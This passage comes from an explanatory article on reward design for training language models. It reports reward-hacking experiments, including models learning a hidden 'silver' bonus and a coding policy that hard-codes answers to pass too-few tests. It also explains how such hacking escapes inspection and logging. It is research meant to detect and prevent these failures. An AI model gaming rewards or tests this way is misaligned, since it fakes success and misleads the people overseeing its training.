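Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 cheating attempts received a lower average advantage under the dense reward. In a group of 16 where one attempt cheats and gets the full 3 points, the cheating attempt has an advantage of +3.87 if the 15 honest attempts all score 0. If partial credit gives five of them 0, five of them 1 and five of them 2, its advantage is +2.02. Wong and colleagues think the higher average reward is the likely cause, but a higher average isn't enough by itself. If all 15 honest attempts scored 1, the advantage would still be +3.87, because GRPO divides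 by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap. Partial credit lowers the advantage in this example by making the honest attempts' scores differ from one another.

This is good evidence that grading the same outcome more finely doesn't make cheating much more or less likely. It is weaker evidence about the two general arguments, because the dense version rewarded only passing tests, it didn't add a primitive with a weakness of its own, and the loophole gave full reward in both versions.

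### When an unrelated bonus competes with the task

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which the exploit was a separate primitive. A 1-billion-parameter model had to write short texts that met up to nine requirements, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. Its reward was a weighted sum of a task score for meeting these requirements and a bonus for including the word "silver". The prompt never mentioned the bonus. The table shows how long the model took to include "silver" in half its responses.

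| How the task score was calculated | Task score during training | Steps until half the responses said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All nine requirements must be met | Near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of nine requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

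When every response in a group gets the same task score, their rewards differ only by whether they contain "silver", so training teaches the model to use the word. An average gives the model something else to learn. This supports the view that a dense reward can slow hacking, although it didn't prevent it here. The figures appear to come from single runs, so the seven-step gap between the third and fourth rows could easily be chance.

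In another experiment, Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which "silver" violates. The model learned to say "silver" even sooner. Many words contain a "v", so the new requirement made the task score harder to raise, and the bonus became the easier way to earn more. A check aimed at a known exploit can therefore lead the model to learn that exploit sooner if it can fail the check and still collect the bonus.

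### Too few tests

A model can cheat even without a dense reward or a separate bonus. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 32 programming tasks, each with only two or three test cases, which the model couldn't edit or bypass.

One task gave a number and asked for the largest common divisor of the two results obtained by combining it with a smaller number in two specified ways. If the given number is one less than a power of two, the answer is its largest divisor other than itself. This is 1 for both 3 and 7, which were the public examples. The policy learned to return 1 for every number of this form, so it failed on 15, where the answer is 5.

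To find such cases, Lu and colleagues ran the passing programs on new inputs and looked for disagreements. A language model then wrote more tests. Over 60 training steps, 88 additions reduced the share of attempts that passed without solving the task from 22.3% to 2.1%. The policy had seen examples of cheating in its earlier supervised training, which may have raised the initial 22.3%.

Here, adding primitives made cheating harder, contrary to the argument that each one is another thing to exploit. The effect depends on how the primitives are combined. If a program has to pass every test, a new test can only shrink the set of programs that earn the reward. But if the scores are added together, a new primitive can also give the agent a way to earn some reward without succeeding, as the brevity bonus did for mathematics problems.

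Requiring every check to pass also has a drawback: more groups provide no signal. If the reward includes a separate bonus, that bonus then has less competition, as the first row of the "silver" table shows. Density alone therefore doesn't predict hacking. A designer also needs to know whether an agent can collect the extra reward while failing at the task, and whether doing so is easier than making real progress.

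### How experts misjudge their own rewards

Designers often answer such questions by trying a reward, watching the agent and adjusting the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards this way under controlled conditions and found two common problems.

One problem was overfitting. An expert who tests each version of a reward with a single learning algorithm may end up with one that works well with that algorithm and its settings but poorly with others. Automatic searches such as DERL carry a similar risk because they also choose a formula by training policies with one algorithm.

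The other problem was that experts rated each state-action pair separately. A learning algorithm maximizes the total reward over the whole attempt, so rewards that look right individually can specify the wrong task. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for arriving, 1 for each step it stays on the path and −10 for a collision. That ranking seems sensible. But if an attempt can last 50 steps, without discounting, a robot that walks up and down the path until time runs out earns 50 points, while one that arrives after 20 steps on the path earns only 30.

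Adding up the reward for a few complete attempts, including some bad ones, would reveal this mistake before any training. This takes much less effort than another round of trial and error and works for any reward the designer can compute by hand.

### What inspection and logging can catch

A composite reward has a possible safety advantage over a single learned score, because people can read the formula and record each primitive separately. The final reward for the crystal generator fits on one line:

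R = −1 + c × (stability + novelty + 1) + 0.4 × diversity

Here c falls from 1 toward 0 as a composition repeats within a group. A reader who knows that the stability score can't exceed zero can confirm that very low energy estimates no longer earn extra reward. But the formula doesn't show the energy model's errors. It also omits the special rule for single-element structures, which is in the surrounding code.

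Inspection has also failed on simpler questions. Two language models and a person overlooked a loop in a reward machine that an agent could repeat to collect more reward. Some formulas from the ALFWorld search looked wrong but trained successful policies.

Logging each primitive can show which part of the reward is causing a change. In the "silver" experiments, a falling task score often meant that the hidden bonus was rising. Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the bonus within groups peaked within two steps of when the habit took hold. That peak is of limited use as a warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no score is always largest when half the attempts satisfy it. Plotting the share of responses with the word would give earlier notice, since that share took about 20 steps to climb from near zero to one half.

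In a real project, however, the designer may not know what to plot. In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the hidden word was "Tuesday". Only 0.16% of the untrained model's stories contained the word, so someone who read 100 of them would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. After 100 training steps, it was in 47.7% of the stories. Training on "Tuesday" also changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, which the designer might have noticed, but training on "copper" had almost no such side effects.

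Designers need separate records for each kind of error. To catch a wrong primitive, they can compare a sample of its scores with an independent measurement. Prakash and colleagues did this with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method that neither the reward nor the benchmark used. The results agreed with 63 of 67 stability claims. The check was inconclusive for another 21 structures with few known competitors, because its comparison omitted the same undiscovered materials as the reward's. About a quarter of the final model's hits are uncertain for this reason.

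A missing primitive doesn't appear in any log of the existing ones, so designers also have to record properties that the reward ignores. Without the single-element penalty, the share of structures with too few competitors rose from 19% to 58% during training, and a count of the elements in each structure showed that nearly all the growth came from structures with only one element. To catch a primitive that runs on the wrong object, designers have to log the exact text or state that it read, because the scores alone can look normal.
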